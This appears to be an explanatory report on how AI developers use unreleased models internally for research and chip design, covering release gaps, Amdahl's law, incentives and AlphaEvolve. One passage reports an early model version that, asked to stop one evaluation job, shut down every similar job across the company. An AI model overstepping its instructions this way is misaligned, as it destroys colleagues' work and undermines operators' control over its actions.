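# Using AI systems inside AI research and chip design before public release

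## What does it mean to use an AI system internally before its release?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often use a new model for their own work before anyone outside can try it. Engineers write software with it and researchers run experiments with it, and some of this work helps develop the next model or design the chips that will train it. *Internal use* means use of an AI system by the organisation that develops it, for its own work. Some authors call this *internal deployment*. *Public release* is when people outside the developer and its chosen partners can first use the system. The *release gap* is the time between the first internal use and the public release.

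*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) concluded that researchers at frontier companies (those that train the most capable models) often start working with new models before the public can, and that they hand more of their work to each new generation. The paper reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that included staff from these companies.

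The usual example is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023 (Fortune, 2023). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) states that the model was available inside OpenAI for six months before that. The figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, which says that training ended in August 2022 and that OpenAI then spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further revision. This is how long OpenAI spent preparing the model, and it doesn't establish when employees began using GPT-4 for their jobs.

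OpenAI used GPT-4 internally before releasing it, including for AI development and to help develop GPT-4 itself. Its launch announcement said the model had already had a large effect on customer support, sales, content moderation and programming. Its GPT-4 product page added that staff had used the model to help create training data for fine-tuning and to improve classifiers, the small programs that sort acceptable text from unacceptable. The release date is a little unclear, because Microsoft had already been running GPT-4 behind its Bing search engine for about five weeks when OpenAI announced the launch, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI debuts GPT-4 after year of training on Azure supercomputer*.

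### From training to launch

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. The resulting base model already has much of the finished model's knowledge but is awkward to use. OpenAI found that most of GPT-4's ability in exams came from pretraining, but that the base model needed careful prompting even to answer questions.

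Further training in behaviour, or *post-training*, turns the base model into an assistant. For GPT-4, OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people write sample answers and rank several of the model's outputs, and training then shifts the model towards the outputs that people prefer. OpenAI also had GPT-4 judge whether replies to risky requests crossed a safety boundary, and used those judgements as a training signal. Developers now run large reinforcement learning stages that improve skills such as coding as well as behaviour, so a model may become much more useful to engineers before post-training ends.

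Developers save copies, or *snapshots*, of a model during development. They may also keep a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and complies with any request, to test what the model is capable of.

Safety testing overlaps with internal use. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 in August 2022, the month training ended, and eventually engaged more than fifty. They tested early versions of the model, and OpenAI retrained it in response to what they found.

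Staff can start using a model before the sequence ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company withheld from general sale because of its hacking ability, describes in unusual detail when staff first got access. Employees could use a snapshot of an earlier model as soon as Anthropic judged it ready from tests during training. For Mythos Preview, the company added a 24-hour check. A small group ran about a dozen quick assessments, one of which replayed a week of real internal coding requests, and research leaders reviewed the results. The wider staff could use the model as an *agent*, meaning with tools that let it act on the company's computers, only after this review.

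Post-training continued afterwards, and Anthropic adjusted it several times because of how early versions behaved when employees used them. Employees at this stage are therefore, in effect, testers as well as users. One researcher asked an early version to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down every similar job that anyone at the company was running. The 24-hour check had missed the most worrying behaviour, which was discovered only in monitored everyday use.

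The company then does product work, most of which matters only to outsiders. Serving a model to the public requires hardware capacity, an interface, a price, acceptable speed and protection against misuse. OpenAI launched GPT-4 with a waiting list for software developers and a usage cap for subscribers because it expected to be badly short of capacity. A few hundred researchers inside the company can use a slow model that has no finished interface.

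Protections against misuse can also leave the public with a different system from the one used internally, even after release. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations with identical *weights*, the numbers set during training. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, while Fable 5 went on general release with extra filters. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two, when a filter detects certain topics, an older and less capable model answers instead. Those topics include cybersecurity, biology and frontier AI development, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. An outside engineer who asks Fable 5 for help designing an AI chip may therefore get the older model's answer.

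### What counts as internal use

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as a developer making a system available only to its own organisation. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) treats it as an umbrella term. The exclusive period may be temporary or permanent, and the system's work may range from small, self-contained jobs to running large parts of a company.

The definition at the start of this section is broader than either of these, since it also covers an OpenAI researcher who works with a model that anyone can subscribe to. Such use is weaker evidence of a head start, because a rival can buy the same help. It therefore matters in every case whether the model was public at the time.

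In the most familiar case, a developer's staff use a model before the public does. GPT-4 is one example. Pistillo adds Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, based on remarks in their developers' reports. The time between internal use and public release has varied widely among later models.

Other models are never released. Stix and colleagues point out that developers experiment with helpful-only versions but don't sell them, because outsiders could misuse them. A company may also decide not to release products for years. The start-up Safe Superintelligence has announced plans for a single product, a safe superintelligence, so every model it trains before then would stay internal. Claude Mythos Preview is a borderline case, because outside partners used it for cyber defence but Anthropic chose not to make it generally available. Outsiders can't tell whether an unreleased model will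 be launched later or never.

Some specialised tools are built for one internal job and have no public version, so it makes little sense to ask about a release gap. Meta, for example, built TestGen-LLM to write software tests and used it only on the code of Instagram and Facebook. Some AI tools for chip design are also of this kind. It helps to check which model such a tool runs on, since a private tool may use a general model that is available to anyone.

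### The work of AI research

Toner and colleagues define *AI research and development* as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Their definition includes data collection, new algorithms and training procedures, tools for models to use, and better hardware. The work divides roughly between the two main jobs at frontier companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments to prevent crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets.

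That division is too coarse for tracking automation, and so are the standard job statistics. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is named after O\*NET, a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. O\*NET's entry for computer research scientists starts with analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, drew up a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six phases. The table gives each phase in the lightly shortened wording of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), next to an invented project in which a team suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at programming.

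| Phase | What it covers | In the invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Is the idea worth a share of the computing budget? |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Choose five data mixes to compare on small models |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the training code and assemble the five mixes |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Train the small models and restart any that crash |
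| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Check whether the best score is a real gain or noise |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Persuade the team in charge of the main model to adopt the mix |

Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5. A 0 means AI adds nothing, a 2 means it speeds up parts of a task that a human still leads, a 4 means it completes most of the task under supervision, and a 5 means it works with little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgement, which it calls quite subjective. It also acknowledges that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble today's human workflow, which a list of human tasks would miss.

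According to OpenAI, an improvement reaches a main training run only after someone has designed it, written evaluations for it, built the infrastructure to test it at scale and caught the bugs. A failure at any of these steps can delay the rest.

### Effective compute and Amdahl's law

Research of this kind contributes to better algorithms, better chips, or more spending on computing power, which are the three inputs to better models. A developer that spends *S* dollars on computing power, using chips that deliver *P* operations per dollar, can perform *S* × *P* operations.

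Algorithms determine how much those operations achieve. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets the same computing power produce a more capable model, and one can count it as if it were extra hardware. Suppose a new training method reaches last year's result with a third of the operations. Each operation now does the work of three. *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by this efficiency:

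effective compute = *A* × *P* × *S*

where *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms relative to some base year, in which it equals 1. To take made-up figures, a developer that doubles its spending, buys chips with 1.5 times the operations per dollar and finds methods three times as efficient has 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute, though it performs only three times as many operations.

A single number for *A* doesn't show how a method's benefits vary across models and tasks. A method may save a lot of computing power on a large model and almost none on a small one, or help with code and not with prose. Epoch AI regards inputs such as effective compute as only rough proxies for what a model can do. The inputs also depend on each other, because researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which use computing power that could have gone into the main training run.

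How much faster *A* can grow when AI takes over part of the research depends heavily on the part that it doesn't take over. The standard way to reason about this is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. Let a piece of work take one unit of time, and let AI speed up a share *f* of it by a factor *s*. The untouched part still takes 1 − *f*, and the rest now takes *f*/*s*, so the whole gets faster by

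1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If the share *f* takes no time, *f*/*s* falls to zero and the speed-up reaches its ceiling of 1/(1 − *f*). Automating half the work can at most double the pace. Automating 90% can speed it up by at most a factor of 10, and automating 95% by at most a factor of 20. Going from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the ceiling, just as automating the first half did. At low shares, the speed-up is only slightly below the ceiling even when *s* is finite. If half the work goes ten times faster, for example, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.

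Suppose the data-mix project takes ten weeks: four of programming, three of waiting for training runs and three of deciding, analysing and talking. If an AI system cuts the programming time to zero, the project takes six weeks, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Waiting for training runs now takes up half of the time instead of 30%, and a better programmer can't shorten the project further. OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort and becoming the bottleneck. It also expects that computing power may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

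The share *f* in the formula is a share of time, not of tasks, so a company that automates forty of Epoch AI's sixty-odd tasks has not necessarily automated two thirds of the work time. Time that people spend checking and correcting the AI's work also reduces the gain. The formula applies only if the work stays the same, but when programming takes less time, the team may try twenty data mixes instead of five, or replace one large training run with many small ones. The ceiling of 1.7 is for repeating the old project. A team that changes its project in this way could learn more than 1.7 times as much in the same ten weeks, or less if the extra experiments all wait in the same queue for chips.

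## Why would a developer put an unfinished system to work on its own research first?

Developers give a new model to their own staff first mainly because expert users lose little when it's wrong and gain a lot when it's right. They do this even though the model is usually at its least reliable then, and those staff are among the most expensive employees in any industry. The gains can also go into the next model, and rivals don't get them. The main drawback is that the same model on the same chips could be earning revenue.

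### Catching the errors

An unreliable tool can still save time if its user can quickly tell a good result from a bad one. Suppose a programming task takes an engineer three hours by hand. An AI tool tries it first and succeeds half the time, and the engineer needs 20 minutes to check the attempt. If the attempt is right, the task has cost 20 minutes. If it's wrong, the engineer discards it and does the work by hand, which brings the total to 3 hours 20 minutes. The expected time is

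20 minutes + ½ × 3 hours = 1 hour 50 minutes

so the tool saves 70 minutes per task even though it fails half the time. More generally, let *T* be the time the task takes by hand, *c* the checking time and *p* the success rate. The expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*, which is less than *T* whenever *c* < *pT*. With these figures, the tool pays for itself at any success rate above one in nine.

If a customer who can't read code has to have someone redo the task to check an answer, the same tool saves nothing. The customer could use the answers unchecked, but half of them would be wrong. If each wrong answer takes *L* hours to put right, corrections take an average of *L*/2 hours per task, which saves time over doing the task by hand only if *L* is less than six. A mistake in a company's payroll software could easily take longer than that to fix.

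Experts miss errors too. If the engineer overlooks one wrong attempt in ten, the tool still saves time overall as long as an overlooked error wastes less than about 26 hours. But a subtle bug in a large training run can waste weeks of computing, so the argument is strongest for work in which mistakes show up quickly.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar comparison in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *How quickly AI could transform the world* (2023). He argued that a driving system that is right 99% of the time is worthless because the remaining 1% are crashes. Code doesn't need the same reliability because a programmer can test a draft before using it.

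A program can often check the tool's output, including whether code runs, whether a new version is faster than the old one, or whether a small model trained in a new way scores higher on a test. The engineer then spends almost no time checking, and the tool can keep trying until something passes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, depends on this kind of automatic scoring.

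Developers can also use a weak model in bulk when its work is easy to check. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in a June 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that AI can raise research output long before it matches a researcher in every respect. It only has to do some parts of the work at a low enough cost that a company can have them done far more often. He expected early systems to be much weaker than people, and developers to run them thousands of times to get the work of one employee.

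Shulman gave several examples of how quantity could make up for weakness:

- A language model can answer the same question many times, and a majority vote among the answers is often more accurate than a single one.
- A system can search more deeply by spending more computing power on each decision, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did.
- A model can write programming problems together with tests, attempt them, and learn from which attempts pass. No company could pay its staff to write a billion such problems.

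Developers now train models heavily on programming problems with automatic tests, much as he described.

Running a model many times on the same problem helps only if there is a reliable test for correct answers or the model is already right more often than not. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten. If it makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, and an automatic test can pick out the one that worked. Voting is less powerful. If each answer to a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 35% of the time, which is worse than a single answer. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but a model that misunderstands a problem once tends to misunderstand it again.

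In the same interview, Patel pointed out that a researcher at OpenAI also has to choose an idea, find a way to approach it and perhaps manage other people. There is no quick test for whether an idea deserves a month of computing power, and fifty mediocre proposals may just give a research leader more to read. Shulman's argument therefore applies better to engineering than to choosing the direction of research.

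### No customers to persuade and fewer rules

Useful technology often takes decades to spread. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson gave the example of the move from paper records to computers, which required companies to retrain employees and get customers used to online forms. His *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) lists further obstacles for AI in the wider economy. Workers and organisations that expect AI to replace them will try to block it, and people will be cautious about handing over decisions even when they have good evidence that a system is safe.

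Davidson expected delays in putting AI to use to matter less in AI research than in the rest of the economy. Researchers understand their own tasks better than anyone else's, they don't have to market the tool to others, and regulation affects them less. The work also suits language models, since it involves little physical activity and there is plenty of code to learn from. He therefore expected AI to affect AI research soon after the systems became capable enough, and the rest of the economy later. He still expected some delay in research, and listed it among the things that could slow progress.

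The early history of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, fits this prediction. It began as a side project of the engineer Boris Cherny. Two days after the first prototype, he started giving it to his team, and the next morning he found a colleague already writing code with it, according to notes on an interview with him, *Boris Cherny Inside Claude Code YC*. He told the colleague it wasn't ready. A version for the wider staff followed in November 2024. About 20% of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day and half by the fifth, according to Gergely Orosz's *How Claude Code is built* (2025). In Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), Cherny recalled that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked whether he was forcing engineers to use it.

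Few companies could get half their engineers to adopt an outside supplier's new product within a week. But the prototype ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic had already released, so only the tool around the model was unreleased. The case is good evidence that a developer's own engineers adopt its tools quickly, but it provides little evidence about the advantage of having a model that nobody else can use.

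The claim that few rules apply has become weaker since 2023. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built and used solely for scientific research and development. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both explicitly mention internal use and require quarterly summaries, but neither defines key terms such as "extensively". A proposed federal law would be enforceable only once a company releases a system externally. For internal use, these rules mostly require reporting, which delays a research team much less than drug approval delays a pharmaceutical company.

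Developers also choose to impose fewer restrictions on their own staff. Kwon and Casper note that a company knows who its employees are, so it can accept the risk of weaker safeguards in return for better performance. An internal system may be able to read private code, change experimental code and start training runs on the developer's computers, which an outside customer's chatbot could not do. These permissions make the system more useful for research but also make its mistakes more serious. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview shut down other people's evaluation jobs, which it could do only because it had access to them.

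### What the help is worth

AI developers pay unusually high salaries. Davidson said in the 80,000 Hours interview that some research engineers earned $500,000 a year or more, so doubling their productivity is worth much more than doubling that of a typical worker elsewhere. At 2,000 hours a year, that salary comes to $250 an hour, and the 70 minutes in the example above are worth about $290. For a worker who costs $25 an hour, they are worth about $29. If running the model on the task costs $50, it is worth using for the engineer but not for the other worker.

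Salary is only a rough guide to what a saved hour is worth. By Amdahl's law, faster programming does little for a team that mostly waits for training runs. If programming is the bottleneck, an hour saved may be worth more than the company pays for it.

A developer also keeps the full benefit of using its own model, whereas a customer usually pays much less for a model than the work is worth. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually*, a 2026 forum post, concludes that a model may be worth more to its developer if kept internal. The post also asserts that developers already keep models internal for longer than safety testing requires. Its examples include a rumour that Safe Superintelligence uses its own models for financial trading, and Anthropic's purchase of the drug-discovery company Coefficient Bio. These are possible ways to profit from internal use, but they don't show how long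 any model has been kept internal.

For AI research, the benefit includes a better next model. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson considered a company that could either sell its best model across the economy or use it to build a better one. If the company believes that AI can automate much of its research, it may prefer the second option, because faster research would put it further ahead. Davidson expected the company to eventually prefer selling its model, once AI-driven research stopped bringing rapid gains.

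A research team can make some improvements to the model it is already using, without waiting for the next one. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson pointed to better prompts, better tools and *fine-tuning* (further training on a small, specialised dataset). Fine-tuning often takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training, and better prompts need no retraining. He said that in some areas, one such improvement raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Shulman similarly said that better software can run on every chip a company already owns, whereas a better chip design helps only the chips it makes afterwards.

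OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* says that the team used early versions of this programming model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. These versions weren't yet public, so this is direct evidence of a developer using an unreleased model in its own research. OpenAI called the model "instrumental in creating itself", but this is a company's description of its own product and gives no measure of how much time the team saved. OpenAI then released the model, so it didn't have to choose between using the model for research and selling it.

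Selling a model also helps a company build the next one, which makes Davidson's choice less stark. Using the model for research improves the algorithms, while selling it brings in money for chips. Which use leads to a better next model depends on how much research the current one can do, and in 2023 that was not much. Davidson's examples of AI helping AI development at the time were programming assistants such as Copilot, chip design, and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. He thought they had sped up progress only slightly.

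### Secrecy and copying

If a developer sells a model that can help with research, its competitors can use it too. If the model makes researchers 30% faster, the developer gains a lead only while its competitors don't have the same speed-up. This is a reason to keep the model internal even if serving it to customers costs nothing.

A developer can sell a model and still withhold this kind of help, as Anthropic does with Fable 5's filters on frontier AI development. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, a rival's engineers get less research help from Fable 5 than Anthropic could get from the same weights without the filters.

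Releasing a model also makes it easier to copy. In *distillation*, a rival without access to the model's weights can send it many questions and train a weaker model to produce similar answers. Most developers use the method legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models. *Release tension*, an April 2026 press article, argues that developers benefit from restricting a model's release partly because this makes the model harder to steal. It cites Anthropic's complaint in February about "industrial-scale" distillation of its models by three Chinese companies.

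Companies with little computing power are strongly tempted to distil, because it is one way they might keep up without matching larger rivals' spending. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

If only employees can use a model, outsiders can't collect its answers to copy it. This protection ends at release, so holding a model back for three months delays copying by about three months. Secrecy also doesn't stop employees from taking ideas to a new job, or other companies from making the same discovery. It is therefore most valuable when a developer is well ahead and expects to use the extra months productively.

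### The pressure to sell

A developer that keeps its best model internal may lose customers to a rival selling a slightly worse one. Staying ahead for long is also difficult. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's programming tool Codex had rapidly closed the gap with Claude Code. Corporate technology departments were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch. Investors also want growth, and the Wall Street Journal reported the same week that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users.

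In 2023, Davidson expected that even companies that prioritised internal use would put some effort into easy commercial applications, to make money and attract investment. If the leading companies didn't, he expected others to specialise in selling them.

The pull of competitive advantage was strong enough that Anthropic debated whether to release Claude Code or keep it for its own engineers, as Orosz reported. It chose to release the tool, which became one of its most important products. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, another set of interview notes, gives a further reason for the wait. Anthropic used the tool internally for four to five months, according to these notes, because it wanted to study how the agent behaved in real work, where failures can appear that laboratory tests miss.

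Internal users can find only some of those failures. Anthropic's engineers are a poor guide to how accountants or nurses will use a model, or where it will fail them. According to Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026), Cherny's team had the task of finding products that would produce useful signals for improving the models. A developer that delays release therefore delays learning from most of its eventual users.

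Research and customers compete most directly for computing power, because a chip running a research agent can't serve a customer's request at the same time. In March 2025, OpenAI launched an image generator so popular that the company couldn't keep up with demand. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that OpenAI moved "a bunch of compute from research" to serve the new users, which he described as sacrificing the future for the present. Gizmodo quoted his remarks in *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*.

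More chips may not resolve the conflict. Brockman later predicted that the world won't have enough compute to meet all the demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. He estimated that 10 to 20 million people use AI agents, compared with about a billion who use ChatGPT. If many more ChatGPT users start using agents, each hour of internal research will displace more paid work.

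### What changes as a product matures

The case for starting with experts weakens as the tool becomes more reliable. The customer who couldn't check the tool's work should have used it only if a mistake took less than six hours to fix. If the success rate rises from 50% to 95%, that limit rises to 60 hours, and the tool becomes worthwhile for many people who previously had to wait.

The advantage of having no customers to persuade also fades. Later versions of a programming agent mostly don't require people to change how they work the way the first one did. A business that already uses a developer's models can often move to a new version with little extra work, especially if its systems are flexible enough to switch suppliers.

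Once a rival has copied a developer's model or independently built an equally good one, the developer protects very little by withholding its model and gives up revenue.

A mature product removes most of the practical obstacles to serving outsiders, but the developer still has commercial reasons to favour its own researchers. Their salaries are high, chips are scarce, and using the system for research still benefits the next model. These reasons may even grow stronger, because a more capable model can do more of the research. But it is also worth more to customers, which strengthens the case for using the same chips to serve them.

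### What AI researchers expect

Opinions within the field vary. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to an interview, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. One question was whether organisations would release AI systems that could significantly speed up AI research or keep them internal.

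Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of all 25 participants, for the looser expectation that companies or governments will increasingly reserve advanced systems for their own use.

The participants' reasons overlap heavily with those above. The table shows how many of the 25 interviews included each one.

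| Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|
| **For keeping models internal** | |
| Preserving a competitive advantage | 12 |
| Limited computing power | 10 |
| Security and preventing the spread of capabilities | 6 |
| **For public release** | |
| Financial pressure | 10 |
| Government intervention | 7 |
| Business model and company culture | 6 |
| Valuable uses outside the company | 4 |
| Secrets will spread anyway | 3 |

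The counts show how often participants mentioned a reason, and a participant who mentioned one may still have reached the opposite conclusion. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, in which case few customers could outbid the research department for compute. A start-up founder thought that people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because the companies have to raise about $20 billion a year and need growing revenue to do it. Some participants expected the US government to step in if a company kept such a system to itself.

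These results are a sample of informed opinion and can't show how common each view is, because participants weren't chosen at random. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants. Claude, an AI system, sorted the transcripts into the categories behind the headline figures. The first author alone developed the list of reasons, so no second reader tested whether the coding was consistent.

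The question was also open to interpretation. Field and colleagues defined the systems as ones that can meaningfully contribute to developing frontier models. Programming agents that anyone could buy in 2025 arguably met that standard already. Participants who predicted secrecy were presumably thinking of something much more capable, and their answers are forecasts about models that didn't yet exist.

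Some participants thought companies did not have to choose between secrecy and release. One PhD student expected companies to train a large model, keep it internal because it was expensive to run and vulnerable to distillation, and sell cheaper models they had distilled from it. Customers would still get new products regularly, but only the developer would use the strongest model.

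## How does AI improve the algorithms and code behind the next model?

AI systems contribute to the next model mainly by searching for better code. They propose a change, a program measures whether it helped, and they try again. Developers have made parts of training much faster this way, though the gain for a whole training run tends to be small. AI systems are less reliable at inventing new training methods or answering open research questions, even though they can now do nearly all the programming for such research.

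### How AlphaEvolve searches for better code

The best-documented example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. This evolutionary system keeps a collection of candidate programs, makes altered copies of the better ones and drops most of the rest.

Consider a *kernel*, a small, heavily used program that carries out one mathematical operation on an AI chip. Suppose this one multiplies large matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in training a language model. The matrices don't fit into the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel has to cut them into tiles, and some ways of cutting are much faster than others. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, describe the search in steps that would look like this for such a kernel:

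1. An engineer supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an *automatic evaluator*, which scores a proposed solution without human judgement. The starting program has to work, but it can be slow. The evaluator checks that the kernel's answers are right and times it.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some programs from its store and puts them into a prompt for its language models.
3. The models propose changes to the code. Gemini Flash, a fast model, produces many candidates, while the more capable Gemini Pro produces fewer but better ones.
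4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
5. The best correct programs go into the store, and the search returns to step 2.

Older evolutionary systems changed code more or less at random, and most random changes break a program. A language model proposes changes that a programmer might try, so more of the candidates run. The method can still work when most of the model's proposals are wrong, because the evaluator discards the ones that fail.

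If the store kept only the fastest programs, it would soon fill with near-copies of one idea. A different idea may be slow at first and overtake the others only after several changes. AlphaEvolve needed 15 changes to reach one of its new methods for multiplying matrices. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to keep the store varied. The first is to group programs by features such as length and complexity and keep the best of each group. The second is to evolve several populations separately.

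Writing the evaluator is often the engineer's hardest job. If the evaluator times a kernel on only one matrix size, the search will probably find a kernel that is fast at that size and slow at others. Google DeepMind's researchers could set up most of their mathematical problems in a few hours. But the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve, spent months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions.

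### What Google gained, and when outsiders got it

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported three gains in Google's own software:

- **Training:** AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications. This made a kernel used in Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- **Attention:** It made FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster. FlashAttention is a widely used kernel for the operation through which a language model relates each word to the others.
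- **Data centres:** It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power.

The data-centre rule deals with what VentureBeat calls "stranded resources". A machine that has run out of memory can't take on another job, even if its processor is half idle. A better rule matches jobs to machines so that less capacity is wasted. In a fleet of a million machines, a gain of 0.7% would be like adding 7,000 machines.

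Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. The system also proposed a change to a circuit in one of Google's future AI chips.

It doesn't always find something new, however. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, which are also easy to score. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

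Google's head start here came more from the tool than from the model. The version of AlphaEvolve that Google DeepMind announced ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which outsiders could already use, but only Google had AlphaEvolve itself. The data-centre rule had by then been in production for more than a year, so an earlier version must have found it with older models.

Google had been using AlphaEvolve's output for at least 18 months before offering the tool to businesses in a private preview, and for about two years before selling it more widely. In May 2025 Google planned early access for selected academics, and on 9 December it opened the private preview on Google Cloud. By May 2026 AlphaEvolve was available to outside companies more generally, according to daily.dev's summary of a Google DeepMind update. One customer, the payments company Klarna, used it to double the training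 speed of a model.

Competitors didn't have to wait that long, because Google DeepMind had published the method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (November 2025) already lists three similar open-source systems. A competitor could run one of these with its own language model, but it would have to write its own evaluators.

### Why a 23% gain becomes 1%

The two training figures together show roughly how much of Gemini's training time the kernel took up. Suppose its share was *f*. A kernel that works 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23 of the time, a saving of 18.7%. The whole run then gets shorter by 0.187 × *f*. Setting this equal to 1% gives

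*f* = 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 5.3%

If "23% faster" instead means that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, *f* is 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. On either reading, the kernel took up about 4% to 5% of training time.

This is an example of Amdahl's law. Doubling the kernel's speed would have shortened training by 2% to 3%, and even a kernel that took no time would have saved only 4% to 5%. For the same reason, the FlashAttention figure is a poor guide to savings in total training time unless one knows how much of that time is spent on attention. The 32.5% was also the best result, and other settings gained less.

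A 1% saving would still take $1 million off the cost of a $100 million training run, and later runs that use the kernel would save too. But it raises effective compute by only about 1%. A developer would need 69 such improvements to halve its training time, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. Most of them would have to come from other parts of the training software, because this kernel has little time left to save.

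Other companies have reported larger gains. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta that develops kernels in hours instead of weeks, and those kernels ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads. These are also gains for individual kernels. OpenAI reported a broader gain. It used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to optimise kernels and cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, according to a Chinese news report by 程 (2026), *OpenAI公布GPT-5.6自进化秘籍！翁荔被曝回归*. Cheaper serving can also help training, because a model in reinforcement learning must produce a huge number of answers. OpenAI announced the result in late July 2026, and outside researchers were using Sol by early August at the latest, so the case is weak evidence for a head start.

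### How much depends on the starting code

Anthropic has reported far larger speed-ups than any of these, in a test it repeats whenever it releases a model. The model is given code that trains a small AI system and asked to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic released Opus 4 publicly but withheld Mythos Preview from general sale.

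A 52-fold speed-up cuts the running time by more than 98%, which would hardly be possible if a company's best engineers had already tuned the code. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world training speed-up.

Comparing the models with each other is more informative, because they all started from the same code. Within a year, Anthropic's models went from achieving slightly less than a skilled person does in a day to achieving far more. The test can't show how Mythos Preview compares with a researcher who has a month.

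METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment that began with code people had already improved many times. The code came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. By March 2026 the record was about 86 seconds. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour.

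METR then gave AI agents the record-holding code and tracked their spending, including the cost of chips for their experiments. It defined the *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which people start to achieve more than an agent for the same money. For the six agents it tested, the horizon was between zero and $3,000. At $2,500 per 1% improvement, $3,000 buys an improvement of only 1.2%.

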